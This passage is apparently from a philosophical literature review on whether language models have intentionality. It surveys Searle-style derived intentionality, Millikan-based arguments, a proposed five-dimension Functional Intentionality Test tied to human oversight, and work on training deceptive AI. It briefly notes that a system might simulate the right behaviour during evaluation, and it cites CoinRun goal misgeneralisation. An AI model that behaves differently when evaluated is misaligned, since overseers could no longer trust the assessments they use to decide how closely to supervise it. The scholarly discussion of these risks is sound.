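*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) starts from Searle's account and distinguishes intentionality that belongs to a system itself from *derived* intentionality, which users or interpreters attribute to it. A shopping list, for example, is about bacon only because people use it that way. Randomness alone doesn't rule out choice, although the title suggests an argument from randomness, since a language model usually produces text by sampling each word from a range of probabilities. In Ward and colleagues' models, an agent may use a private source of random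 numbers and still act for a reason, as a goalkeeper might when tossing a coin to decide which way to dive. It is harder to settle whether a language model's states are about anything.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument that the words of large language models do have intentionality. Grindrod relies on Ruth Millikan's theory that words are about things when they perform their function by means of a mapping between words and the world. The paper replies that even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model performs the mapping *intentionally*. It finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them.

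The connection may also run the other way, with words needing a speaker's intentions in order to mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that specific intentions to refer or communicate are often needed to settle what an ambiguous word means. These intentions can be implicit, and a speaker may be unable to report them, so it is hard to show that a model lacks them just by asking it. The guarantee test might help. If a model writes "the bank of the river", we could tell it that the reader already knows which kind of bank it means, and see whether it drops the last three words. If it consistently did, that would be some evidence that it had added them to prevent a misunderstanding, though it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks that only a conscious speaker can mean something.

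Others set aside what goes on in the system and look for behaviour that resembles intention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies Bratman's contrast between desires and commitments to AI agents, and argues that a system doesn't become more of an agent just by being able to do more. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

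- *purpose*, or keeping to a stable objective;
- *foresight* of consequences;
- *volition*, or starting things without a prompt;
- *temporal commitment*, or persisting through interruptions;
- *coherence* between means and ends.

The system's average score puts it in one of five levels, and systems at higher levels would need closer human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a program that drafts contracts and proposes negotiating positions. They estimate its score at about 3, the second-highest level, and suggest a lawyer should have to approve the key clauses it drafts. They also point out that designers can lower a system's score, for example by giving it less persistent memory.

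The test measures persistence, which Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out. But Chiappetta and Mahari haven't yet tried it on real systems, and they warn that a system might simulate the right behaviour during an evaluation. Because the test averages its scores, a system that scored 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would get 3.2 and still reach the second-highest level, although it would be odd to say that something with no objective intends anything. The five dimensions also don't test whether the system would act differently if the result were already guaranteed.

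*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to how people design a system. It keeps the consequence that an agent can't intentionally cause what it can't influence. If causing a certain outcome is the reason for an algorithm's structure, that outcome is intentional. This approach avoids deciding whether a language model has intentions of its own, since its designers have them. It would not cover outcomes that nobody designed the system to produce, such as a goal that emerges in training. For example, the first CoinRun program learned to run to the right and ignore the coin.
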